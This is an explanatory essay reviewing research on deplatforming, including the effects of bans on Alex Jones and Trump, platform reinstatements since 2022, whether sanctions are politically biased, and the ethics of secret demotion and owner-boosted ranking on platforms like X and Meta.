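Some critics predict that banning someone will cause a Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. Alex Jones, an American radio host who called the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting a staged operation, claimed that being banned would strengthen him. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, tested the prediction on Jones, the British commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the American comedian Owen Benjamin. They examined more than 49 million tweets from the six months before and after Twitter banned each man.

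After the bans, tweets about Jones, Yiannopoulos and Benjamin fell by 92% on average. Part of that fall was mechanical, because people who had been demanding a ban stopped once they got it, and nobody could reply to an account that no longer existed. Tweets naming Jones's account dropped from about 520 a day to 3. Compared with similar people who kept their accounts, the fall was 64% for Jones, 81% for Yiannopoulos and 79% for Benjamin. These drops are still large, but they also include some of the mechanical effect, because users could still reply to the people who kept their accounts.

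Twitter data also can't show whether people kept following Jones elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on any one platform. It covers 165 bans of 101 influencers between 2016 and 2021, and compares influencers who had just been banned with others who were banned later. Suppose monthly searches for a banned influencer fall from 1,000 to 400, while searches for one not yet banned fall from 1,000 to 800. Without the ban, the first influencer would presumably have had about 800 searches, so the ban halved searches for him.

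Attention rose in the month of the ban and then declined. A year later, the bans had reduced Google searches by an estimated 63% (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and Wikipedia views by an estimated 43% (24% to 57%). The intervals are wide, but neither comes close to zero. Any Streisand effect seems to last weeks rather than months.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the true effect is probably larger than estimated, because the scandal that leads to a ban usually brings the speaker extra attention. That is likely in most cases. But a speaker can also lose sponsors and admirers over a scandal, in which case the estimate would include losses caused by the scandal rather than the ban.

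Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that platforms consider temporary bans, which made up a third of their sample. They found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans in how much each reduced attention to influencers, but their estimate is so imprecise that either kind could be much more effective. They have stronger evidence that bans reduced attention to popular influencers proportionally more than to obscure ones.

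Searches and page views also measure curiosity better than devotion, because a fan who has bookmarked Jones's website doesn't need to look him up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that bans mainly reduce "spontaneous" attention, meaning attention from people who would come across a speaker without seeking him out.

### Followers who stay

On January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter banned Donald Trump. It also removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. This was the largest test of how a ban affects other users. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) followed more than 500,000 active users, whom they had matched to voter records to make sure they were real people, and counted links to websites known for misinformation.

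Fewer such links circulated after the bans. The banned accounts could no longer post them, and their followers also shared fewer. Many heavy sharers left Twitter without being banned. According to *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), a summary from the University of California, Riverside, the panel included about 600 "super sharers", and their number fell by more than half. About 650 people had been sharing material from QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a cabal of child abusers, and about 200 were still doing so two weeks later.

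McCabe and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the decline the bans caused, because the attack happened at the same time. Events may well have mattered a lot. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that misinformation on Twitter dropped straight after the 2016 election but stayed high after the 2020 one until January 6. Once Congress had certified the result, people hoping to overturn it had less reason to post about it. Followers of banned accounts also had fewer posts to pass on, so they could share less without changing their minds.

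*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) compared Twitter users with Reddit users to help separate the effect of the bans from the effect of the events around them. Reddit users saw the same news, but Reddit had no purge on the same scale. The study used the news sites that 793 Twitter users linked to, all of whom had been surveyed before the bans, to estimate their politics day by day. Immediately after the purge, these users shared more extreme sources, a shift about as large as moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. Within a few weeks they had returned to their earlier level, and they kept moving towards the centre. Matched Reddit users showed neither the initial shift nor the later movement towards the centre.

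This looks like a short backlash followed by moderation. However, the 793 had to still be active on Twitter, and conservatives were more likely than others to have stopped posting or closed their accounts by April 2022. If the angriest people left, their departure is part of the reason the platform became milder.

Tone has changed less than reach. Jhaver and colleagues tracked about 9,000 supporters of the three men they studied and used software to score the toxicity of their tweets from 0 to 1. The median score for Jones's supporters fell from 0.162 to 0.159, a change too small for readers to notice. For Yiannopoulos's supporters, it fell from 0.192 to 0.168. The typical supporter also tweeted 9% to 19% less, depending on which man they supported.

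Some supporters reacted in the opposite direction to those medians. Of Jones's 2,935 supporters, 934 posted significantly more after his ban and 1,234 posted significantly less. Jhaver and colleagues write that the bans "fired up a small set of supporters to post more than before", but 934 is almost a third of Jones's supporters.

Reddit's "Great Ban" of 2020, which closed nearly 2,000 communities, had similar effects. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16 million comments by 17,000 affected users. About 16% of users left Reddit. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but 5% of users became at least 70% more toxic.

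Thomas and Wahedi (2023), both employed by Meta, offer some reason in *Disrupting hate* to think that such anger fades. They studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once, and sampled 26,359 people who had seen or reacted to those members' posts. The timing of each operation depended on when investigators had gathered enough evidence, so audiences whose operation had not yet happened made a fair comparison group. The study needed a comparison group because the George Floyd protests began while it was under way, and views of hateful posts jumped in every audience.

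Before the operations, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. Afterwards they saw about a tenth fewer, with a decline even in hateful posts from people Facebook had not removed. The organisations' most frequent viewers saw and posted more hateful material at first, but within two months they were seeing and posting less than before the operations.

Facebook used its own software to identify hateful posts, and outsiders can't check the individual data. Thomas and Wahedi also infer from the brief backlash that the most enthusiastic followers had not found the organisation elsewhere, because otherwise they would have become less active on Facebook at once. That doesn't follow, because angry people can join a new site and complain on the old one in the same week.

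An audience that becomes less hateful after a removal may still stay united. Zhong and Zhang, in *Subdued but Unbroken*, examined 12 million tweets by about 9,000 supporters of the Proud Boys, a far-right group whose accounts Twitter removed in August 2018. The supporters largely kept their ties to one another and their identification with the group, and some seem to have reached out to wider networks.

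None of these studies measured belief directly. The closest attempt is probably Jhaver and colleagues' count of 20 phrases linked to the three banned men, though even a reliable count would show only what people wrote. By their estimates, 13 phrases became less common after the bans and 7 became more common. But those estimates depend heavily on an assumed trend. Tweets with the tag "#qanon8chan" fell from 159 a day to 58, yet the estimated effect of Jones's ban is a 90% increase, because under the assumed trend the tag would have faded even faster.

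### Followers who move

Banned speakers and their followers often regroup on sites with looser rules, such as Gab, Telegram and BitChute. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2020) followed two Reddit communities that built their own websites after Reddit sanctioned them. One supported Trump and the other consisted of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. After the move, both communities shrank and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of the Trump community showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

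Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' 2024 paper reviews similar results for people who lost their Twitter accounts and reappeared on Gab under the same names. They posted more on Gab, and more abusively. But these people cared enough to start again, so they can't represent everyone Twitter banned.

Harsher rhetoric isn't inevitable either. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) cites research on Gettr, another alternative to Twitter, which found that politically polarised users were less toxic there. This is probably because they met fewer opponents to insult.

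Bans work least well on people who have already chosen a fringe site. After the Capitol attack, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a network popular with the far right. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* reports that Parler's users spent more time on similar sites, and their total activity did not fall significantly. By contrast, most of Jones's casual viewers on YouTube had no reason to go looking for him.

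A speaker who moves to another platform can apparently lose most of his audience and earn more from the rest. Zhong and Zhang cite a study of video-makers who received a surge of bitcoin donations after moving from YouTube to BitChute. They also cite research on far-right channels which found that alternative sites could not make up for the visibility lost on YouTube.

Whether a smaller, angrier community is an improvement depends partly on its size and on how much abuse each member posts. In a hypothetical community, 1,000 people each write ten posts a week and 5% of the posts are abusive, which makes 500 abusive posts. After a ban, 300 of them move to another site, where each writes twelve posts a week and 10% are abusive. The community's total falls to 360. If 450 had moved, it would have risen to 540. In both cases, the proportion of abuse doubles in what the people who moved read, and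 everyone else reads less abuse.

The answer also depends on the harm in question. If the worry is that extremists will recruit or harass ordinary users, losing the large audience matters most, and the evidence favours bans. If the worry is violence by a few committed people, the mood among those who moved matters more than their number. These studies did not measure violence, so they can't settle that part of the argument.

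### The reversals since 2022

Since late 2022, the largest platforms have let many banned speakers back and dropped some of the rules that excluded them.

| Date | Company | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Restored Trump, then announced an amnesty for most suspended accounts | Two user polls run by Elon Musk |
| Early 2023 | Meta and YouTube | Restored Trump | A lower risk of violence; YouTube also cited voters' interest in hearing major candidates |
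| December 2023 | X | Restored Jones | Another user poll |
| January 2025 | Meta | Ended outside fact-checking in the US, allowed harsher speech about immigration and gender, and limited automated enforcement to serious violations | Too many mistakes and too many limits on political debate |
| September 2025 | YouTube | Promised a way back for creators banned under Covid and election rules it had since dropped | Free expression |

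YouTube announced its decision in a letter to a congressional committee that was investigating government pressure on platforms. Under the pilot scheme that followed, a banned creator can apply for a new channel after a year but doesn't get the old subscribers back. X restored old accounts with their followers, so speakers returning there don't have to rebuild their audience as those on YouTube do.

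Some speakers rarely post after a platform lets them back. Trump already had his own network, Truth Social, when Musk restored his account, and he posted on X only once between then and August 2024.

### What returning accounts do

Far less research exists on reinstatement than on bans. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers* doesn't cover Musk's November 2022 amnesty for banned Twitter accounts, because its attention data end that September.

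An earlier study, *I'll be back* (2021), compared tweets by restored accounts before their suspension and after their return, and found similar levels of disgust and of positive or negative feeling. This result doesn't support the speculation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues that temporary bans work partly by making people more careful. But people can stop breaking the rules without changing the emotional tone of their tweets. Twitter had also restored these accounts under its old management, so they may have little in common with those in the amnesty.

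Research on Twitter under Musk has mostly measured the whole platform. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) reports that in the month after the purchase, posts by a set of contentious users got 70% more retweets than before, while posts by a comparison group got 28% more. The contentious users got about a third more retweets than the general rise in activity would explain (1.70 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.33). For likes, the difference was only about a tenth. The study did not examine restored accounts separately, so it can't show how reinstatement affects a speaker's reach.

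*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before Musk bought the platform, and that it stayed high until at least May 2023. The increase began just before he took over, so the accounts he later let back under the amnesty could not have started it. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes under Musk, who dismissed much of the staff, changed how verification worked and attracted new users who expected looser rules.

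There seems to be no good published estimate of how restored accounts affect the tone, beliefs or behaviour of the people who see them. Researchers can't assume that restoring an account reverses the effects of banning it, because the leader's community may have scattered for good or the ban may have made the leader more famous. They could at least estimate the effect on reach by applying the method Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used for bans, comparing accounts that X restored early with those it restored later.

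Companies could also explain their decisions better. A commentary in Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming reduces overall attention to online figures* asks how anyone can evaluate Meta's and YouTube's decisions about Trump without seeing how they assessed the threat of violence.

### Do bans fall more heavily on one side?

American conservatives have long complained that platforms punish them more than liberals, and the data support this complaint. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mohsen Mosleh of the Oxford Internet Institute and his colleagues studied 9,000 Twitter users during the 2020 election. Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Joe Biden's to lose their accounts later, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*.

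The same users also shared far more links to unreliable news sites. Suppose a platform suspends 10% of the people who regularly share such links, whatever their politics, and nobody else. If 20% of conservatives and 5% of liberals share them, the platform will suspend conservatives at four times the rate of liberals (2% versus 0.5%) without any bias in enforcement. MIT Sloan (2024) summarises the study as concluding that unequal sanctions are not in themselves evidence of biased policies. The study doesn't show that Twitter was fair, which would require comparing how it treated conservatives and liberals who had behaved in the same way.

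One objection is that the result depends on who decides what counts as unreliable. Reason, a libertarian magazine, anticipated this when it contrasted the study with claims of bias made by JD Vance, now the US vice-president. Professional fact-checkers may lean left, so using their list of bad websites could bias the measurement. Mosleh and colleagues therefore also used ratings by ordinary people, including Republican-only panels. Even by the Republicans' ratings, Trump's supporters shared more links to untrustworthy sites. The researchers found similar patterns in data from 16 countries.

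Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used X's Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. Users write these corrections, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. Widely seen posts probably attract more notes, so if X's ranking gives conservative posts more reach, as Gauthier and colleagues found in 2023, some of the gap could come from exposure.

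Critics who allege bias have a better reply, which is that a company can enforce a rule evenly and still have chosen it because of whom it would catch. Platforms wrote detailed rules about election fraud and Covid, two subjects on which the American right disagreed most with official bodies. Platforms also made some wrong judgements. In October 2020, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on files from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, later called this a mistake. In early 2021, Facebook removed claims that the Covid virus was man-made, then allowed them again a few months later.

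Counting suspensions can't answer this complaint, because a ratio gives every case the same weight, and one blocked story three weeks before an election may matter more than hundreds of justified bans. But a few conspicuous errors don't establish a pattern, and companies had a reason unrelated to party for writing rules about a pandemic and a disputed election. Proving bias would require evidence of why they chose those rules, or a comparable falsehood on the left that they knowingly allowed.

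In 2026, similar complaints came from the other side. Wells (2026) reported in September, in *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions*, that the suspended accounts belonged to venues, publications and community figures. In October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Trump, and Meta then apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta's suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts without a clear explanation, and that critics call this censorship.

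Mosleh and colleagues' argument applies here too. A list of suspended queer accounts doesn't show how often Meta suspends comparable accounts of other kinds, just as the number of suspended conservatives doesn't show how Twitter treated liberals who shared the same links. Meta could publish those rates. Until it does, neither group can show it is a target or be confident that it isn't. In June, Meta's Oversight Board said the way the company deactivates accounts raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

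## Is choosing which controversial voices to allow itself manipulative?

If Meta published its suspension rates and they were the same for every political group, a critic could still object that one company was deciding whom billions of people come across. Unequal treatment would be a misuse of that power, but the critic's broader complaint is that choosing the speakers manipulates the audience even when the company chooses fairly.

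### The argument, premise by premise

The complaint rests on four premises:

1. A platform cannot avoid deciding which contested figures stay and how far their posts spread.
2. These decisions predictably change what users see and believe.
3. Users rarely see the decisions or the grounds for them.
4. The decisions do not change beliefs by giving users reasons.

An influence looks like manipulation when its effects are foreseeable, it is hard to notice, and it works without regard to reasons. This argument doesn't assume that the company lies or favours one side, so a company can't answer it just by showing that it means well.

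The first premise is nearly certain. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, points out that giving someone an account amplifies him, compared with not giving him one. The philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks companies should make as few decisions about whom to allow as possible, because Facebook, Twitter and YouTube have become public forums and must be as neutral between speakers as a government. Howard replies that Facebook would then have to carry pornography, which almost everyone thinks it may remove. His objection would not apply to a narrower duty to admit every political opinion. But a company with that duty would still have to decide what counts as a political opinion and in what order to show the posts.

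The evidence for the second premise is much stronger on what users see than on what they believe. Bans reduce the attention a speaker gets, but no study has directly measured how they change followers' beliefs. Bolet and Foos did find that people agreed more with an extreme-right activist after hearing an unchallenged interview with him. So a company can predict that a ban will shrink a speaker's audience, but it can only guess how much opinions will change.

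The third premise is true of only some decisions. Twitter's ban of Trump was public, but users don't notice when their feeds leave out a doctor whose posts the platform has demoted.

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess. Banning someone doesn't answer their arguments, but the remaining users still form beliefs from the arguments they read, so the influence works partly through reasons, although somebody else has chosen which ones. *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* (Aird 2022) discusses a similar example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a judge withholds some evidence from a jury because it would mislead them. The jurors then reason normally about the evidence they have. Few people would call this manipulation, since courts do it under known rules and to reach a correct verdict, but it would be manipulation if the judge did it to protect a friend.

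Even if all four premises were true, most definitions of manipulation would require more. Susser and colleagues require the influence to target a weakness, and Noggle requires an attempt to make someone go wrong. Klenk's definition comes closest to being met, because a company may not care whether the posts it leaves up give people good reasons. The premises describe a large influence that users can't easily detect, but to show that a decision is manipulative, a critic also has to show how or why the company made it.

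### Editors, librarians and bookshops

The premises apply to a newspaper editor about as well as to a platform. She can't print everything, her choices affect what readers believe, readers never see the articles she rejects, and rejecting an article gives readers no reasons. The same is true of librarians and booksellers. If the argument worked, all of them would be manipulators, and calling a platform manipulative would hardly be a criticism.

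Supporters of the argument can reply that platforms work on a different scale. Meta said it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, according to the 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* from the company's review body, the Oversight Board. The Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Scale makes a wrong more serious, but it doesn't make an honest choice manipulative, just as printing more copies of a true story doesn't make it false.

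Personalisation is a better reason to treat platforms differently. Everyone who passes a bookshop sees the same window and can notice what is missing. When feeds differ, a user who doesn't see a speaker can't tell whether other users do, or whether the absence is due to the company or the user's own past behaviour. So a platform can hide a decision that a bookshop would have to make in public.

Platforms also have fewer substitutes than newspapers. A reader who dislikes one newspaper can buy another, but a user who leaves Instagram may lose touch with her friends. The lack of substitutes matters less for hearing a particular speaker, who usually also has a website or podcast, so a ban mostly affects people who would never have looked for him.

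Howard accepts that platforms are important to public debate, and notes that opinion pages and television debates are too. He thinks this importance means platforms should justify their decisions publicly, not that they must be neutral between opinions. The same seems true of their scale, which makes secrecy harder to defend but doesn't make selection wrong.

Platforms can also say that users chose a moderated service. Castro, Pham and Rubel (2020) argue in *Epistemic Paternalism Online* that people can reasonably expect whoever curates a news feed to use some discretion, especially against misleading material. Few people would want a feed without moderation, since it would fill with spam. But agreeing to a set of rules doesn't mean agreeing to everything the company does without telling users. Some users also stay only because everyone else does, like the students who would have paid for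 the whole campus to leave TikTok. Their presence is weak evidence that they approve of the moderation.

Users can assess a rule if it is published. If a company bans a doctor under a rule against harassment, they can see that the ban isn't evidence about his medical claims. A vague rule is much less useful. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the code X released in 2025 and found labels for "slop", "spam" and "low quality" that the language model Grok assigns to posts. Nothing in the release defines these terms. The audit also found 13 places where running code depended on something X had left out, including the ranking weights, which X published the following year.

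Finally, a platform can reply that it can't avoid influencing people, because any selection of voices would. Castro and colleagues limit this defence by distinguishing between affecting people and using them. Affecting people without their consent is often unavoidable, but using them means relying on their presence or participation to achieve one's own ends. A platform that takes down a fraudulent post affects the people who would have read it without using them, whereas one that keeps an inflammatory speaker for the sake of the furious replies uses the people who write them.

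### Five decisions about one speaker

A platform might host a broadcaster with two million followers who makes false claims about vaccines and has urged his audience to harass nurses. The company could deal with him in at least five ways. Because the speaker is the same in each, comparing them makes it easier to see how much the company's methods and motives matter.

- Announced ban: It closes his account for harassment, under a published rule that it applies to everyone.
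- False reason: It closes his account and blames the harassment, when in fact he had criticised a major advertiser.
- Secret demotion: It leaves his account open, lowers the reach of his posts and tells nobody.
- Profitable exception: It bans other people for the same harassment but spares him, because the outrage he causes keeps users on the platform.
- Owner's favourite: The owner likes his opinions and has engineers raise his posts in the ranking.

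The table shows whether each decision manipulates the audience on the three accounts that depend most on what the company is trying to do.

| Decision | Hidden influence | Attempt to cause a mistake | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced ban | No | No | No, if the company only wants to stop the harassment |
| False reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret demotion | Yes, if it exploits users' assumption that they see a fair sample | Yes, if the company wants users to misjudge how common his views are | Yes, if the company wants to sway users by whatever works |
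| Profitable exception | Yes, if the company knows that it is exploiting their anger | Yes, if it wants them angrier than it thinks they should be | Yes |
| Owner's favourite | Yes, if the boost is secret and exploits their trust in popular posts | Yes, if the owner expects them to mistake reach for merit | Yes, if he would boost the posts whatever reasons they gave |

The announced ban is the easiest to defend, since its purpose is to protect the nurses. Some users will wrongly take it as proof that his vaccine claims are false, but the company isn't trying to make them think so. Its position would be much weaker if it had written the rule to catch him and then presented it as a general standard. The stated reason would then describe his conduct accurately but misrepresent the company's motive.

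Giving a false reason is manipulative on all three accounts, even if the broadcaster deserved a ban. Users come away with a false belief about why people get banned, and they don't learn that advertisers can get a critic removed. Clear public examples are hard to find. Banned speakers often say the official reason was a pretext, but proving it would usually take internal records.

### What is wrong with secret demotion?

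The philosopher Étienne Brown objects to demotion of this kind in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He treats it as a form of hidden moderation, a term he uses only when the platform judges a post undesirable. It doesn't cover a post that reaches nobody because the system predicts few reactions. His examples include comments that only their author can see and posts that don't appear in searches for their hashtag.

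Brown first considers whether this wrongs the author. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to an institution's power have a right to an explanation, so that they can follow its rules and contest its mistakes. Authors can't do either if they don't know about the penalty. But some philosophers doubt that this right exists, and Vredenburgh limits it to institutions that people can't realistically avoid. Brown thinks large platforms probably qualify, because a candidate for office can hardly win without them, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

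His main argument is about citizens in general. Members of a democracy have a duty to help make its institutions fair, including the fairness of people's chances to influence politics. They can't do this if they don't know whom the platforms are holding back. A company that creates this ignorance and profits from it wrongs everyone trying to fulfil the duty, including people who have never opened an account.

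The argument has the practical advantage of not requiring proof of bias. The news organisation The Markup found that Instagram heavily demoted non-graphic war images, but found no evidence that it treated pro-Palestinian images worse than pro-Israeli ones. Meta's staff could probably have settled the question with internal data. In Brown's view, it is wrong in itself that outsiders had to spend months on the question and still couldn't answer it.

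He may claim too much, though. Many companies profit from complicated products and trade secrets that make it harder to judge whether society is fair, and it would be odd to say that all of them wrong every citizen. His argument works best where secrecy serves no other purpose, and he accepts that it sometimes does. If a 40-year-old man keeps sending friend requests to 14-year-olds, for example, the platform should not tell him that it has restricted him.

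Brown's two arguments also call for different remedies. X is testing a feature that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. X says it wants them to be able to find out whether a platform is limiting their reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). This would help an author contest a penalty. It does less for a citizen who wants to know whether X restricts one movement more than another, unless many users pool their results or X publishes totals for each group.

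Brown doesn't describe hidden moderation as manipulation, and often it isn't. A company that secretly demotes a spammer isn't trying to influence anyone's opinions. But if it demotes a broadcaster so that users will think hardly anyone agrees with him, it is trying to make them misinterpret what they see. The two demotions look the same to outsiders.

### Sparing a speaker because outrage pays

Meta's cross-check programme treated some rule-breakers more gently than others. When Meta's systems judged that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta normally removed it. If the author was on a special list, the post stayed fully visible while people reviewed it again, and it could go through five stages of review before Meta took it down.

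According to the Oversight Board, decisions about listed users took more than five days on average, and about twelve for posts from the United States. One decision took 222 days. Meta said that most people see a post soon after it is posted, so a late removal prevents little harm. In the best-known case, the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

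Meta described cross-check as protection against mistakes, and the evidence partly supports this. Depending on the period, between 30% and 90% of the listed users' posts were found to be within the rules after further review. But the Board concluded that Meta had built the programme mainly to serve business interests. The lists included "business partners", which the Board took to include celebrities who attract and retain users. Meta also considered how senior the executives were who would have to deal with a mistake, which favoured users who could complain to top executives. Meta didn't tell users that they were on a list. It renamed the list-based part of the programme in April 2024.

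This is good evidence that Meta spared rule-breakers for commercial reasons, but not that it did so because of the outrage they caused, since a footballer can be good for business without making anyone angry. The evidence about outrage comes from research on ranking. A study of 715 American users of X, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, found that the algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger and that replies in particular raise their visibility (24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). The effect was stronger for Democrats, as Bonk (2026) also notes in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. This may be because X's ranked feed shows them more conservative posts than they would otherwise see.

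If a company that ranks posts this way also spares speakers from bans to keep users angry, it is exploiting a bias through its choice of speakers. Suppose two people harass nurses in the same way, but one gets 10,000 furious replies to each post and the other gets 100. The company bans the second and keeps the first. They differ only in how strongly users react, so the company is choosing speakers by the same standard its recommender system uses to choose posts. This can meet both conditions for exploiting a bias, because users lose time and calm they would rather have kept, and the company earns money from that loss.

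A platform can end up favoring inflammatory speakers without anyone planning it. If a company tested each new enforcement rule on a sample of users and dropped any rule that reduced their time on the app, rules that remove provocative speakers would tend to fail more often than rules that remove dull ones. After a few years, the most inflammatory rule-breakers would still be there. Facebook did something similar with posts that users considered "bad for the world". The New York Times reported in November 2020 that a first test of demoting these posts reduced how often people opened the app, and that Facebook then approved a weaker demotion.

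On the accounts that require a deliberate attempt, this gradual version becomes manipulation only when somebody notices the pattern and decides to keep it. It meets Pepp and colleagues' condition earlier, since the speakers remain on the platform partly because of their effect on users. On Graff's view, the company is to blame if it could have foreseen and avoided the risk to users' autonomy.

The nurses have a separate complaint that doesn't depend on manipulation. Howard argues that a company is complicit in a wrong if it provides the space for it, could foresee it and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. He compares platforms to a parking garage whose owner won't install lights and is partly responsible for robberies there, even though he doesn't want them to happen. Howard thinks amplification makes the complicity worse, as selling a terrorist a larger weapon would. A company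 that chooses not to remove the broadcaster and recommends him to strangers therefore wrongs the people he targets, whether or not it manipulates his audience.

### When the owner chooses

The best-documented case of an owner changing the ranking concerns his own posts. In February 2023, Elon Musk's tweet about the Super Bowl got 9.1 million views, while President Joe Biden's got nearly 29 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon, the system was multiplying the score of his tweets by 1,000 and exempting them from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed.

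Musk called the report "bogus" and said that Twitter would sue the employee he held responsible (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). Independent data partly support the report. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) found that views of Musk's tweets jumped between 13 and 16 February, while views of Biden's did not. Musk also got more likes and replies, but the share of viewers who reacted stayed the same. If his tweets had become more interesting, that share should have risen.

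The data can't confirm the factor of 1,000 or show who ordered the change. Platformer also reports that some engineers thought Musk's tweets had been appearing only about half as often as they should, so part of the jump may have come from fixing that problem. In their audit that same month, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified Musk far more than any other account. But he had nearly 129 million followers, and they could not separate a special boost from the ordinary effect of his fame.

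The boost seems to have spread Musk's words beyond Twitter. Gravino and colleagues compared how often words from his tweets appeared in other people's posts about him before and after each tweet. The words became about 70% more common on Instagram and 62% more common on Facebook than in the previous week, with no clear change on Reddit. Many users also resented the boost, and tweets with the hashtag #BlockElon increased more than tenfold.

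That reaction makes the episode a poor example of hidden influence. Users could see that something had changed, and Musk joked about it the next day. A 20% boost for a dozen commentators he agreed with would have been much harder to notice and might have influenced opinion more.

There is some evidence of quieter favouritism, but not towards particular opinions. In March 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, citing Platformer, that Twitter had been giving extra visibility to 35 prominent accounts, including those of the basketball player LeBron James and the left-wing congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as well as Musk's. The code Twitter released that week contained a category called "author_is_elon", which senior engineers said they used only to track how his tweets performed (Capelouto, 2023, *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm*).

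Twitter also sold reach to paying subscribers. Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four for people who followed them and by two for everyone else. The 2025 release no longer applies these boosts, but the ranking model still uses an author's subscriber status as an input, and outsiders can't tell how it affects ranking.

An uneven outcome does not prove that an owner has tuned the ranking. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often 436 German politicians posted with how often their posts appeared in X's default feed. Politicians from the far-right AfD, which Musk had publicly supported, wrote 15.2% of the politicians' posts but 37.9% of those that appeared. Politicians from the BSW, a left-wing populist party, wrote 1.4% of the posts but 10.6% of those that appeared. So the AfD appeared 2.5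 times as often as its share of posts would suggest, and the BSW more than seven times as often.

Ordinary engagement-based ranking fits the figures better than Musk simply promoting the AfD, the party he supported. The AfD and the BSW may both attract more likes and shares than their rivals, whereas it would be strange for the BSW to gain so much more if Musk were just favoring the AfD. The figures don't rule out a smaller additional boost for the AfD. To detect one, researchers would have to compare posts that X's model predicted would do equally well.

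X has a tool that could make such tuning easy. Bekavac and Mayer found that the Grok layer, when switched on, labels the political leaning of posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for statistics, and nothing in the 2025 release uses it for ranking. But the release leaves out some parts of X's system that could use the label, so outsiders can't verify that it is only for statistics.

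Suppose an owner secretly promoted commentators because he believed they were right. On Noggle's account, he would not be trying to give users false beliefs by promoting those views, since the standard is what he believes to be true. He would still be manipulating users if he expected them to think the commentators were becoming popular on their own merits, because he would know that was false. A newspaper owner who prints his friends' columns creates less of this confusion, since readers know that somebody chose the columns.

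### Deciding for users' own good

A company might say that it excludes people to protect its users from false beliefs. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what people can find out, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or know. Howard's main argument for moderation doesn't depend on paternalism. He thinks platforms must act against threats, incitement and other speech that wrongs or endangers people, just as a bystander must rescue a drowning child if he can do so with little sacrifice. Because platforms also provide the space where this speech appears, he thinks they must look for it and not just wait for complaints.

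This duty covers the broadcaster's calls to harass nurses, but not speakers who are merely offensive or mistaken. Howard favors a more moderate approach to misinformation than a general policy of bans. He thinks one person's doubts about climate change do no serious harm, but a platform can make such posts dangerous by gathering and promoting thousands of them. It may then be enough for the platform to stop promoting the posts and leave them up for followers and people who search for them.

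Castro and colleagues defend interference for users' own benefit. Their example is Click-Gap, a measure Facebook announced in 2019. It demoted websites that got far more of their traffic from Facebook than their popularity elsewhere would suggest, on the theory that such sites were often unreliable. They argue that nobody affected could reasonably reject this treatment, since users could still follow and post what they liked. They add that most people want their beliefs to be accurate, so shielding them from falsehoods disguised as news supports their autonomy.

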